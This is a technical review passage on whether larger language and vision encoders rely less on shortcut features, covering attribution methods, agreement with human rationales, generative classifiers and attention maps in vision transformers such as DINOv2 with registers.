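*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that two things predict how much a model uses a feature: how easily the model can extract it after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide for using it. Tu and colleagues changed the evidence, while Warstadt and colleagues mainly changed the pretraining. Linguistic features could be easier to extract from a larger encoder, but so could surface features. Repeating the 20 tasks with the Ettin encoders would be a good way to test this, because they vary widely in size but share the same pretraining data.

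Text-generating models of different sizes have also been compared on ambiguous examples, although the examples appear in the prompt and don't change the model's weights. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) gave models ten worked examples of whether someone had been right to take a bet. In all ten, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model could judge either by the odds or by the outcome. In the final question, the odds and the outcome conflicted. For instance, a bettor with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5 happened to win. Small models guessed, but in several model families, larger models increasingly followed the outcome and scored below chance. The trend reversed in the largest PaLM models, and GPT-4 got every question right. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) later found that Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini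 and o3 were mostly near-perfect on this kind of task. But newer models can still follow misleading features. When asked to predict students' grades without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, though worked examples largely corrected this. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that smaller vision-language models still beat larger ones on a minority of subtasks, but with step-by-step prompting the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost.

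### Whether the advantage of size begins in pretraining

Bandel and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger encoders to pretraining, because increasing encoder size improves perplexity more on improbable sentences than on probable ones. One explanation they offer is that larger encoders can memorise more rare patterns, which later helps them learn from counterexamples.

The link looks less straightforward in their results for smaller BERT models. The last column gives mean accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS after six epochs, where 50% is chance.

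| Encoder | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 | 50.2 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 | 49.5 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 | 75.3 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-mini, perplexity improves by about the same proportion on both kinds of sentence, and it improves more on improbable sentences only at larger sizes. More importantly, perplexity on improbable sentences falls by 85% from BERT-tiny to BERT-base while HANS accuracy barely changes. A further 15% reduction, from 11.2 to 9.5, accompanies a jump of more than 22 points in HANS accuracy. An encoder may have to cross a threshold, but there is no reason in the perplexity scores to expect one in that range.

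RoBERTa-base does far better than BERT-base on HANS despite its higher perplexity (14.1) on improbable sentences. This isn't a clean counterexample, because the two encoders divide text into different tokens, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. Bandel and colleagues point out that RoBERTa has lower perplexity than a BERT of the same size in a proper comparison.

A more basic problem is that both sentences in a counterexample can be ordinary. The combination of high word overlap with the label "non-entailment" is rare in MNLI, but perplexity does not measure that combination.

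Researchers could test this explanation by stopping a large encoder's pretraining early, while it is still no better than a fully trained small encoder at predicting improbable sentences. If the large encoder still did better on HANS after fine-tuning, its perplexity on rare text could not explain the advantage. If the advantage disappeared, the explanation would become more plausible, though early stopping would also weaken other abilities.

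### Changing the training objective

Ordinary classifiers learn the probability of a label given an input, *p*(label | input). Once a classifier can predict most labels from a shortcut, its loss on those examples is low, and they provide little further pressure to learn the core feature. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, reversed the task by training models to estimate the probability of an input given its label. The classifier then chooses

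predicted label = the label with the highest *p*(input | label) × *p*(label)

Li and colleagues classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and chose the label that gave the lowest error. To remove noise well from a bird photograph, the model has to account for the bird as well as the background. For text, they trained a model to predict each word of a comment after seeing its label.

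They trained every model from scratch and chose settings by ordinary validation accuracy, without using information about the shortcuts. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, they used Camelyon17, which tests tissue classifiers on images from a new hospital, and FMoW, which tests satellite-image classifiers on different years and regions. The table gives accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the others.

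| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The improvement on CivilComments was accompanied by a drop in in-distribution accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%. Model size might explain the image results, because the generative models had 395 million parameters, while the smallest ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, had 26 million. Li and colleagues therefore tried ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 with several training settings. The larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On FMoW, ResNet-101 did better than ResNet-50, but ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

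They conclude that ordinary classifiers make poor use of extra capacity. The result applies only to the sizes they tested, since even ResNet-152 has just 60 million parameters or so. Their text experiment is a better control because it used the same architecture and number of parameters for all the objectives:

| Training objective on CivilComments | In-distribution accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
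|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| Predict the text from the label | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning to predict the comments did not help unless the model saw the label first. BERT also learns by predicting text, but it does so on billions of words before it sees the task, while this model learned only from the comments in the dataset.

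Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each example changed the models during training. In the ordinary classifier, majority examples soon had almost no influence, and the influence of minority examples declined later. In the generative classifier, both groups continued to influence the weights. This fits the idea that the ordinary objective stops providing a useful signal once the shortcut works.

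Making the generative classifiers larger improved both in-distribution and OOD performance on FMoW and CivilComments. On Camelyon17, however, a small model did much better at the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on limited training data. A different objective can therefore make extra parameters useful, but doesn't always do so.

The advantage of the generative objective also depends on having a core feature that predicts the label consistently. Li and colleagues compared two linear classifiers on synthetic data similar to that used by Sagawa and colleagues. The generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut after only 16 examples, while the ordinary one relied on it until it had thousands. With a core feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.

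These results agree with those of Pham and colleagues, who also found no general benefit from size in networks trained from scratch. They don't contradict the gains that larger pretrained encoders show on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on CelebA, and pretraining improved its results but did not close most of the gap with the generative classifier. They did not test larger pretrained networks. Generative classifiers also take a lot of compute to run. The diffusion version has to process each image 100 times for every possible label.

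A change of objective can also help large models more than small ones. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) trained T5, BART and GPT-2, which are text-generating models, at sizes between 140 and 774 million parameters to write a human-style explanation after each answer. Within each family, the larger models gained more robustness from the explanations. On commonsense questions, the large versions of BART and GPT-2 generally improved, while smaller models tended to rely more on shortcuts when trained on the full dataset. On natural language inference, explanations helped BART and GPT-2 when training data were scarce, but often reduced robustness when there were more data. Training a model to give good reasons for its answers therefore does not ensure that it uses those reasons when answering.

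## Whether larger text encoders use the words that people mark as evidence

Test scores are only indirect evidence of which words an encoder used. For more direct evidence, researchers can compare the words that an attribution method scores highest with a human rationale, the words that a person marks as evidence for the label. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) compared 16 text encoders and found that agreement between the two mostly fell as encoder size increased. Agreement should have risen if larger encoders rely more on core features and people mark those features.

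### Two methods for scoring words

Abnar and Zuidema introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It follows the attention weights through all the layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the classifier:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices that the layer computes in parallel. Row *i* of the result, Ā, holds the weights that token *i* gives to every token.
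2. Average Ā with the identity matrix *I*. Each layer adds its input to its output, so a token also keeps some of its own information: Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 *I*
3. Multiply the matrices of all *L* layers: rollout = Â(*L*) × … × Â(2) × Â(1)
4. Take the row for the classification token, a special token whose final vector goes to the added classifier. The entries in this row are the scores, and they add up to one.

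Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks and the vectors that the attention weights multiply, so a high score, like a high attention weight, does not necessarily mean that a word influenced the prediction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the encoder's vectors change. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that the scores are also the same whichever label the classifier predicts.

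Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the prediction. It starts with the output score for the predicted label and divides this among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance passed from *j* to *i* = relevance of *j* × (contribution of *i* to *j* ÷ all contributions to *j*)

Suppose the score for "positive" is 4 because one unit contributes 3 and another contributes 1. These contributions are the units' relevances. If "wonderful" supplied two-thirds of the first unit's input and "acting" supplied one-third, the unit passes 2 to "wonderful" and 1 to "acting". A unit that contributed to several others adds up the relevance it receives from each. This continues down to the token vectors, where a token's score is the sum of the relevances of its vector's components.

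This basic rule keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. Transformers need modified rules because attention is not a simple sum of inputs. Jakobsen and colleagues used a version by Ali and colleagues that aims to preserve the total. Ali and colleagues had found that rollout and relevance propagation often select unrelated words, so the choice of method could determine the result of a size comparison.

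### Measuring agreement with a person

Attribution methods give every word a score, whereas people simply mark some words and leave the rest. To compare the two, Jakobsen and colleagues selected the *k* highest-scoring words in each text:

*k* = number of words in the text × average share of words that the group of annotators marks

The average share was between 30% and 33% on all three datasets. They then calculated

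token-level F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the words selected by the method that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the words marked by the person that the method also selected.

For example, the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is simply wonderful" has nine words, so *k* is 3. If the encoder's highest-scoring words are "drags", "but" and "wonderful", and a reader marks "acting" and "wonderful", they share one word, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.40. Another reader might mark "drags", "but", "acting" and "wonderful", because the sentence contrasts a fault with a strength. The encoder's highest-scoring words are unchanged, but precision is now 1, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86.

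### Sixteen encoders and six groups of annotators

The encoders ranged from ALBERT-base to DeBERTaV3-large and included versions of BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM. Two of the datasets, DynaSent and SST-2, concern sentiment. DynaSent contains sentences from customer reviews, and SST-2 contains critics' film reviews. The third, CoS-E, contains commonsense questions with five possible answers each.

Jakobsen and colleagues recruited Black, Latino and White annotators and split each group into people under 36 and people over 37. After exclusions, 744 people had annotated about ten texts each. They chose a label for each text themselves and then marked the words that supported it. For the commonsense questions, the instructions asked them to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer. The comparison used only texts on which all six groups chose the same label, which left 209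 from DynaSent, 152 from SST-2 and 161 from CoS-E.

Larger encoders generally predicted the labels better. The table gives the Spearman correlations between their size and their token-level F1 against the human rationales.

| Dataset | Attention rollout | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | −0.4 (p = 0.000006) | −0.3 (p = 0.004) |
| SST-2 | −0.3 (p = 0.0009) | 0.0 (p = 0.86) |
| CoS-E | −0.4 (p = 0.00002) | +0.5 (p = 0.00000006) |

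Under rollout, agreement fell as encoders got larger on all three datasets. Under relevance propagation, it fell on DynaSent, did not change on SST-2 and rose on CoS-E. The two methods therefore show opposite trends for the same encoders on CoS-E's commonsense questions.

Jakobsen and colleagues also looked at distilled encoders, which are small models that learned to imitate larger ones. These results use relevance propagation:

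| Encoder | Token-level F1 | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 6 layers | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| MiniLM, 12 layers | 0.27 | 0.045 |
| DistilBERT | 0.29 | 0.064 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.36 | 0.065 |
| Average of all 16 encoders | 0.29 | 0.054 |

They conclude that distilled encoders agree with people more overall. This conclusion depends mostly on DistilRoBERTa, since the other three distilled encoders have an average agreement of 0.29, the same as the full set. The two MiniLM encoders have the same width, and the one with fewer layers agrees more with people, but a single pair is little evidence of a general effect.

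Agreement also depended on which annotators' rationales the encoders were compared with. On the sentiment datasets, the encoders matched older annotators better than younger ones in every ethnic group except White annotators on SST-2. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was unrelated to encoder size.

### How strong the trend is

The very small p-values overstate how certain the trend is. Each correlation pools six scores, one per group of annotators, for each of 16 encoders. The p-values are what one would get if these 96 scores were independent. But an encoder's six scores all come from the same attributions, so the effective sample size is closer to 16. With 16 observations, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. None of the negative correlations is that strong, and the positive one on CoS-E is borderline. Averaging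 each encoder's six scores before calculating the correlations might strengthen them somewhat.

The low agreement between encoders and people is another reason for caution. If a method selects 32% of the words at random and a person marks 32%, precision, recall and F1 all average 0.32. Variation in how many words people mark lowers F1 slightly. The average encoder scored 0.29 under relevance propagation, about the same as random selection. Pairs of annotator groups agreed with each other more, scoring between 0.60 and 0.67 on DynaSent, between 0.52 and 0.64 on SST-2 and between 0.41 and 0.52 on CoS-E. Some encoders did better than chance, but a modest trend among scores this low is weak support for the claim that small encoders use better evidence than large ones.

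The 16 encoders also come from several families, so they differ in much more than size. ALBERT-large, for example, has as many layers as BERT-large but a small fraction of the parameters. Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned all the encoders with the same settings, which probably suited some better than others. They did not measure out-of-distribution accuracy, so even a clear trend in agreement would not show how agreement relates to generalisation.

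### Rollout scores change with depth alone

Rollout has a further problem in comparisons of size, because it multiplies one matrix per layer and larger encoders usually have more layers. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of a real encoder. Suppose a text has two tokens and every layer has the same attention matrix:

A = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]]

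Averaging A with the identity matrix gives

Â = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]]

The rows differ by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in the first column. Each further layer multiplies this difference by 0.7, so after *L* layers it is 0.7 to the power *L*.

| Layers | Token 1's score in row 1 | Token 1's score in row 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.438 | 0.343 |
| 4 | 0.747 | 0.507 | 0.240 |
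| 12 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.014 |
| 24 | 0.6667 | 0.6665 | 0.0002 |

After 24 layers the two rows are practically identical, so the scores are nearly the same whichever token feeds the classifier. Adding layers can also change how the words rank. If token 2 feeds the classifier, the scores come from row 2, where token 2 scores higher with three layers or fewer and token 1 scores higher with four or more. An analyst who marked the top-scoring word would mark a different one in the deeper network, even though the attention in each layer is the same.

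Real layers have different attention patterns, and the calculation does not imply that the words favoured in a deep network will agree less with people. But the larger encoders in this study also tend to be deeper. The four largest all have 24 layers, while DistilBERT, DistilRoBERTa and the smaller MiniLM have six. Some of the fall in agreement under rollout could therefore come from the method rather than from the words that the encoders use. The fall was less consistent under relevance propagation, which does not simply multiply attention matrices. Comparing encoders of equal depth but different widths would separate the effect of size from that of depth.

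### Plausibility and faithfulness

An attribution is plausible if it agrees with human rationales, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. The comparison by Jakobsen and colleagues measures plausibility. When agreement is low, the encoder may have used poor evidence, the attribution method may have picked words the encoder did not use, or the encoder may have used good evidence that the annotators did not mark. For example, in the question "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?", one person might mark "people standing" and another "a line outside".

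Human rationales are sometimes too short to support the prediction at all. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, removed every word that people had not marked and checked how far the model's probability for its original prediction fell:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, probability from the full text − probability from the marked words)

A sufficiency of 1 means that the marked words alone support the prediction as well as the full text does. In one example, a model had to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. A person had marked the release date in the evidence but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005.

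Carton and colleagues found that human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler and were less accurate, on five of six datasets. They did not compare sizes of the same encoder, and a text reduced to a few words is unlike anything in RoBERTa's fine-tuning data. Still, if more capable encoders make more use of context, they could use better evidence while matching short human rationales less closely.

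A cleaner size comparison comes from Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, who tested four sizes of DeBERTaV3, from 22 to 304 million parameters. Their attribution method, LIME, hides random sets of words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The weights of the linear model become the word scores. They measured plausibility as overlap, the number of words that both LIME and the person selected divided by the number that either selected. For faithfulness they used

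comprehensiveness = probability from the full text − probability without the top-scoring words

and added up the results of removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words. The e-SNLI data are sentence pairs like those in MNLI, with human rationales. The table gives averages over 100 examples per dataset for the two word measures.

| DeBERTaV3 | e-SNLI accuracy | e-SNLI overlap | e-SNLI comprehensiveness | CoS-E accuracy | CoS-E overlap | CoS-E comprehensiveness |
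|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 92.0% | 0.282 | 0.726 | 33.1% | 0.233 | 0.304 |
| Small | 92.2% | 0.259 | 0.724 | 33.6% | 0.231 | 0.316 |
| Base | 93.1% | 0.254 | 0.764 | 35.9% | 0.235 | 0.356 |
| Large | 93.2% | 0.256 | 0.778 | 37.8% | 0.230 | 0.391 |

Agreement with people hardly changes with encoder size, and the small drop on e-SNLI is about the size of the sampling error. Within one model family and with a different attribution method, there is neither the decline that Jakobsen and colleagues found nor the rise we would expect if larger encoders generalised better because they relied on the right features. The test is not demanding, because the encoders differ in accuracy by little more than a point on e-SNLI.

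Low plausibility is not evidence of low faithfulness, so the flat agreement does not support Heyen and colleagues' inference that LIME's explanations become misaligned with the models' internal processes as the models grow. An encoder can become more accurate by using words that people leave unmarked, and LIME could identify those words correctly. Heyen and colleagues' own measure of faithfulness was highest for the largest model on all three datasets they tested. But that measure is not neutral between sizes, because a more confident encoder starts from a higher probability, which can drop further when words are deleted. Carton and colleagues recommend dividing comprehensiveness by the drop from deleting the whole text, which would correct for this.

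### Word scores in text-generating models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, report a more favourable effect of size in Qwen3, a family of text generators. They looked for cases in which the model with 0.6 billion parameters broke an instruction by choosing a wrong token, and in which a different token at that point would have led to a correct answer. In one case, the user had forbidden commas and the model preferred a comma to "and". Tan and colleagues applied a form of relevance propagation to the difference

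score for the wrong token − score for the right token

so that a word with negative relevance supports the right choice. About 55 of the 265 failures on their instruction-following test met the criteria.

The words of the instruction did not favour the right token on average in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, but they clearly did in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion. This change appeared in cases that the larger models corrected and was nearly absent in those they still got wrong. Hiding the highest-scoring words, about two on average, was enough to reverse the wrong choice, which suggests that the scores reflect words that influenced the choice.

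Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models improve in the intended way, but two features of the design weaken this conclusion. They selected cases that the smallest model got wrong, so almost any other model would look better on them. Relevance propagation also divides up the score difference, so when a larger model comes to prefer the right token, negative relevance has to appear somewhere. It appeared in the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer written so far, so the shift is less specific to the instruction than one would expect if the larger models had simply learned to use the instruction more.

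Training can also change how closely a model agrees with people about which words matter, even when its size stays fixed. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, fine-tuned three text generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters to check claims against evidence. They scored each word by multiplying its vector by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that vector. Over ten epochs, the correlation between accuracy and agreement with human rationales was between 0.70 and 0.97. Accuracy and agreement both tend to rise during training, so this does not show that one causes the other. Agreement after fine-tuning was modest, with F1 scores of 36 to 39 out of 100, compared with 34 for randomly chosen words.

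### Testing attribution methods with planted shortcuts

Since at least 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention can explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace found that different attention patterns could yield equivalent predictions, which Heyen and colleagues cite as a reason to avoid attention-based scores. This finding shows only that the prediction did not require one particular pattern. The pattern the network computed may still have carried the information. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* defends rollout on these grounds, arguing that attention is part of the route by which information reaches the classifier. But rollout does not measure how much information from each word travels along that route.

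Comparing attention with other attribution methods cannot settle the matter, because those methods disagree among themselves. In one film review, the word "eastwood" received the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, report this example and propose a test in which the researcher knows the right answer in advance:

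1. Add new tokens to the vocabulary and insert them into copies of real training texts, with the label of each copy determined by the inserted tokens.
2. Train a model on the original texts and the altered copies together.
3. Confirm that it uses the shortcut. It should score close to 100% on new texts whose labels depend only on the inserted tokens, while a model trained on the original texts should score 50%.
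4. Apply the attribution method and calculate precision, the share of the top *k* words that are planted tokens, where *k* is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut.

The experiment used three planted shortcuts. In the first and simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if a second token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table shows precision for BERT on short film reviews.

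| Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the components | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The top two rows use the same gradients and differ only in whether they take the mean or the length of each word's gradient vector. Positive and negative components cancel in the mean but not in the length. LIME finds the single token almost every time but often misses part of an ordered pair. Results also depend on the network. Gradient × input finds the single token every time in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, but only 29% of the time in BERT.

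Bastings and colleagues did not test rollout or relevance propagation, and they warn that results could differ for models of another size or depth. A method that works well on six layers and badly on 24 would make human agreement appear to decline with size even if all the encoders used the same words. A direct test would be to plant one shortcut in each of the 16 encoders and check whether both methods find it equally often.

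A planted shortcut can also show whether steering an encoder towards human rationales changes its behaviour. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa with the same kind of attention penalty as Ferreira and colleagues, and added a control that steers attention towards randomly chosen words. On ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the random words often helped about as much as the human ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues think the penalty mainly adds noise, which keeps the encoder from overfitting. Higher OOD accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence that better reasons caused the improvement.

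The results were different when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in a share of 500 film reviews so that exclamation marks indicated a positive review and question marks a negative one. They tested the encoders on reviews with the punctuation reversed and on unaltered reviews. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for one type of penalty per encoder.

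| Encoder | Altered training reviews | Test reviews | No steering | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 25% | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| BERT | 75% | Unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | Reversed | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa | 75% | Reversed | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Here the human rationales helped much more than random words, although the shortcut still affected the encoders substantially. Other types of penalty often produced smaller gains. These results give some support to the causal claim, at least where a strong shortcut fails at test time. However, the change was not reflected in scores from SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's contribution by varying which words are present. Attribution scores can therefore miss a difference in reliance that is obvious from the encoder's errors.

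### Size, signal words and unfamiliar questions

The most informative experiment would measure encoder size, use of known signal words and out-of-distribution accuracy together. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein came close in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022), where they fine-tuned four sizes of BERT and one RoBERTa to answer questions such as "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" The signal word is "earlier", because replacing it with "later" reverses the answer.

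They made two altered versions of each question, one using an opposite that occurred in the training data and one using an opposite that did not. They also used two attribution methods to check whether the signal words scored significantly higher than other words in the question. Occlusion replaces a word with a mask token and measures how much the score for the answer changes. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a masked text to the real one. The last two columns give the percentage of questions on which the signal words scored significantly higher, apparently counting only questions that the encoder answered correctly in both the original version and the altered version with the opposite from the training data.

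| Encoder | Original, F1 | Familiar opposite, F1 | Unfamiliar opposite, F1 | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 16.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 42.0 | 82.2 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 67.0 | 33.8 |

The two large encoders are the most accurate on unfamiliar wording, though BERT-medium beats BERT-base. Guessing between two films would be right about half the time, so BERT-small and BERT-base are not far above chance. Even RoBERTa-large's accuracy drops by about 22 points when the opposite is unfamiliar. Ray Choudhury and colleagues infer that the encoders learned particular words rather than a general idea of comparison.

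Occlusion suggests that larger encoders use the signal words more, whereas integrated gradients suggests that they use them less. Ray Choudhury and colleagues think occlusion is more likely to be right because it agrees better with the encoders' answers. They also say that a high score for these words may be a bad sign. BERT-small got 87% of the original questions containing "earlier", "first" or "older" exactly right, but only 28% of the others. Those three words are common in the training data, so BERT-small may have depended on a few frequent words instead of learning to compare.

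Even if occlusion is faithful, the table provides little support for the causal claim. From BERT-medium to BERT-base, use of the signal words rises by 27 points while accuracy on unfamiliar opposites falls by six. From BERT-base to BERT-large, use falls slightly while accuracy rises by more than ten points. RoBERTa-large gains a further 8.5 points in accuracy with almost no change in use. Much of the large encoders' advantage probably comes from something other than greater use of the signal words, such as better representation of what rarer comparative words mean.

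In the same study, Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested models on questions that require working out whom a pronoun refers to. They rewrote 100 passages so that the answer changed, and F1 on these rose with model size, from 29.4 for BERT-small to 50.8 for BERT-large and 70.7 for RoBERTa-large. The attribution results again moved in opposite directions under the two methods, but they are much less certain here, because the percentages are consistent with samples of only six questions for BERT-small and 33 for RoBERTa-large.

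## Whether larger vision encoders attend to the object

For images, the object's outline serves the same purpose as a human rationale does for text. If larger vision encoders depend more on core features, the regions they use should fall on the object more often. Most visualisations of the regions a vision transformer uses are attention maps. These can be badly misleading, especially in large models, because a background patch may hold information that came from the object.

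### From patches to an attention map

A vision transformer first cuts an image into equal square patches. A 384 × 384 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. A learned linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds to it a vector that encodes the patch's position. The network processes these vectors together with a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. After the last layer, the class token's vector usually represents the whole image.

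In every layer, the class token produces a query vector *q* and each token *j* produces a key vector *k*ⱼ. The attention weight is

*a*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) ÷ sum over all tokens *i* of exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ)

leaving out a scaling constant. To draw an attention map, researchers usually take the class token's weights in the last layer, average the several sets that the layer computes in parallel, and lay them out in the shape of the image.

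Reading the map as a display of evidence requires two assumptions, both of which can fail. A patch's vector must still describe that patch when it reaches the last layer, and the class token must get its information from the patches in that layer. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, use the term "patch integration assumption" for the idea that the class token gathers its information from the relevant patches.

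### Attention on the bird in Waterbirds

Ghosal and colleagues examined attention in ViT-Base after fine-tuning it on Waterbirds, where the background usually predicts the type of bird. They used attention rollout, which combines the attention matrices of all the layers. For each of the 576 patches, they found the one, five or ten patches it attended to most and marked them on the photograph. In their examples, the marked patches lay on the beak, the claws and the plumage. One example showed a waterbird on land, a counterexample to the usual link between bird and background.

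They were intrigued that patches all over the image attended most to the same few places. Rollout could produce much of that agreement by itself, since multiplying attention matrices over 12 layers tends to make the rows of the product similar. Rollout does not explain why those places were on the bird. But the evidence is a few pictures, with no count of how often the pattern holds across the test set.

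Ghosal and colleagues also changed the attention at test time. They stopped each patch from attending to patches beyond a certain distance, while the class token could still attend to the whole image. As they shortened the distance, worst-group accuracy and the consistency of predictions when the background changed both fell steadily. At a distance of two, the network got every image in the smallest group wrong. They conclude that attention across the whole image makes the network more robust.

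The experiment shows that this network's resistance to the shortcut depends on long-range attention. However, the network had never trained with the restriction, and one trained with local attention from the start might behave differently. To recognise a bird by its shape, the network has to combine patches some distance apart, but it can recognise water from a single patch. The restriction would therefore probably damage the core feature more than the shortcut in any network that uses both.

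Both experiments used only ViT-Base, so they cannot show that attention improves with size. ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small might also attend to the bird but be worse at recognising it.

### Background patches that describe the whole image

Attention maps from some other encoders look much worse. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The maps had bright spots on empty background. In the giant, 40-layer version, the output vectors at these spots had norms (lengths) about ten times those of the others. Most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150.

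Darcet and colleagues compared six model sizes, and only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had these high-norm patches. In the giant model, they appeared around layer 15, and only after a third of training. They occurred where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a stretch of plain sky, so the network could discard the patch's own content without losing much information.

To find out what the vectors contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single patches from the giant version. One model was trained to predict the patch's position in the image, and another to reconstruct its pixels. For the classification tests, they picked one ordinary or high-norm patch at random from each image and tried to classify the image from that patch alone.

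| Test | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| Pixels, error (lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Car model, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The high-norm patches contain less information about their own position and pixels than ordinary patches do, but far more about the whole image. In photographs from the collection that supplied the birds for Waterbirds, a single high-norm patch, typically from the background, is enough to identify the species 85% of the time, against 19% for an ordinary patch. On ImageNet the advantage is only three points. Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks reuse redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

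An attention map of such a network could show the class token attending to a patch of sky even though the information it takes from that patch is about the bird. High attention on a background patch is therefore poor evidence that the network relies on the background.

Darcet and colleagues propose giving the network somewhere else to store this information. They added extra tokens, called registers, which have learned starting values and don't correspond to any part of the image. The network discards them at the end. After retraining with four registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP (which learns from images and captions) and DeiT-III (which learns from labels) no longer had high-norm patches. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots from DINOv2's maps.

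Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. It rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP, and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III. A method that locates objects from DINOv2's patch vectors improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. So a vision encoder's maps can become far cleaner without the encoder becoming much better at classifying images.

### Smaller models have them too

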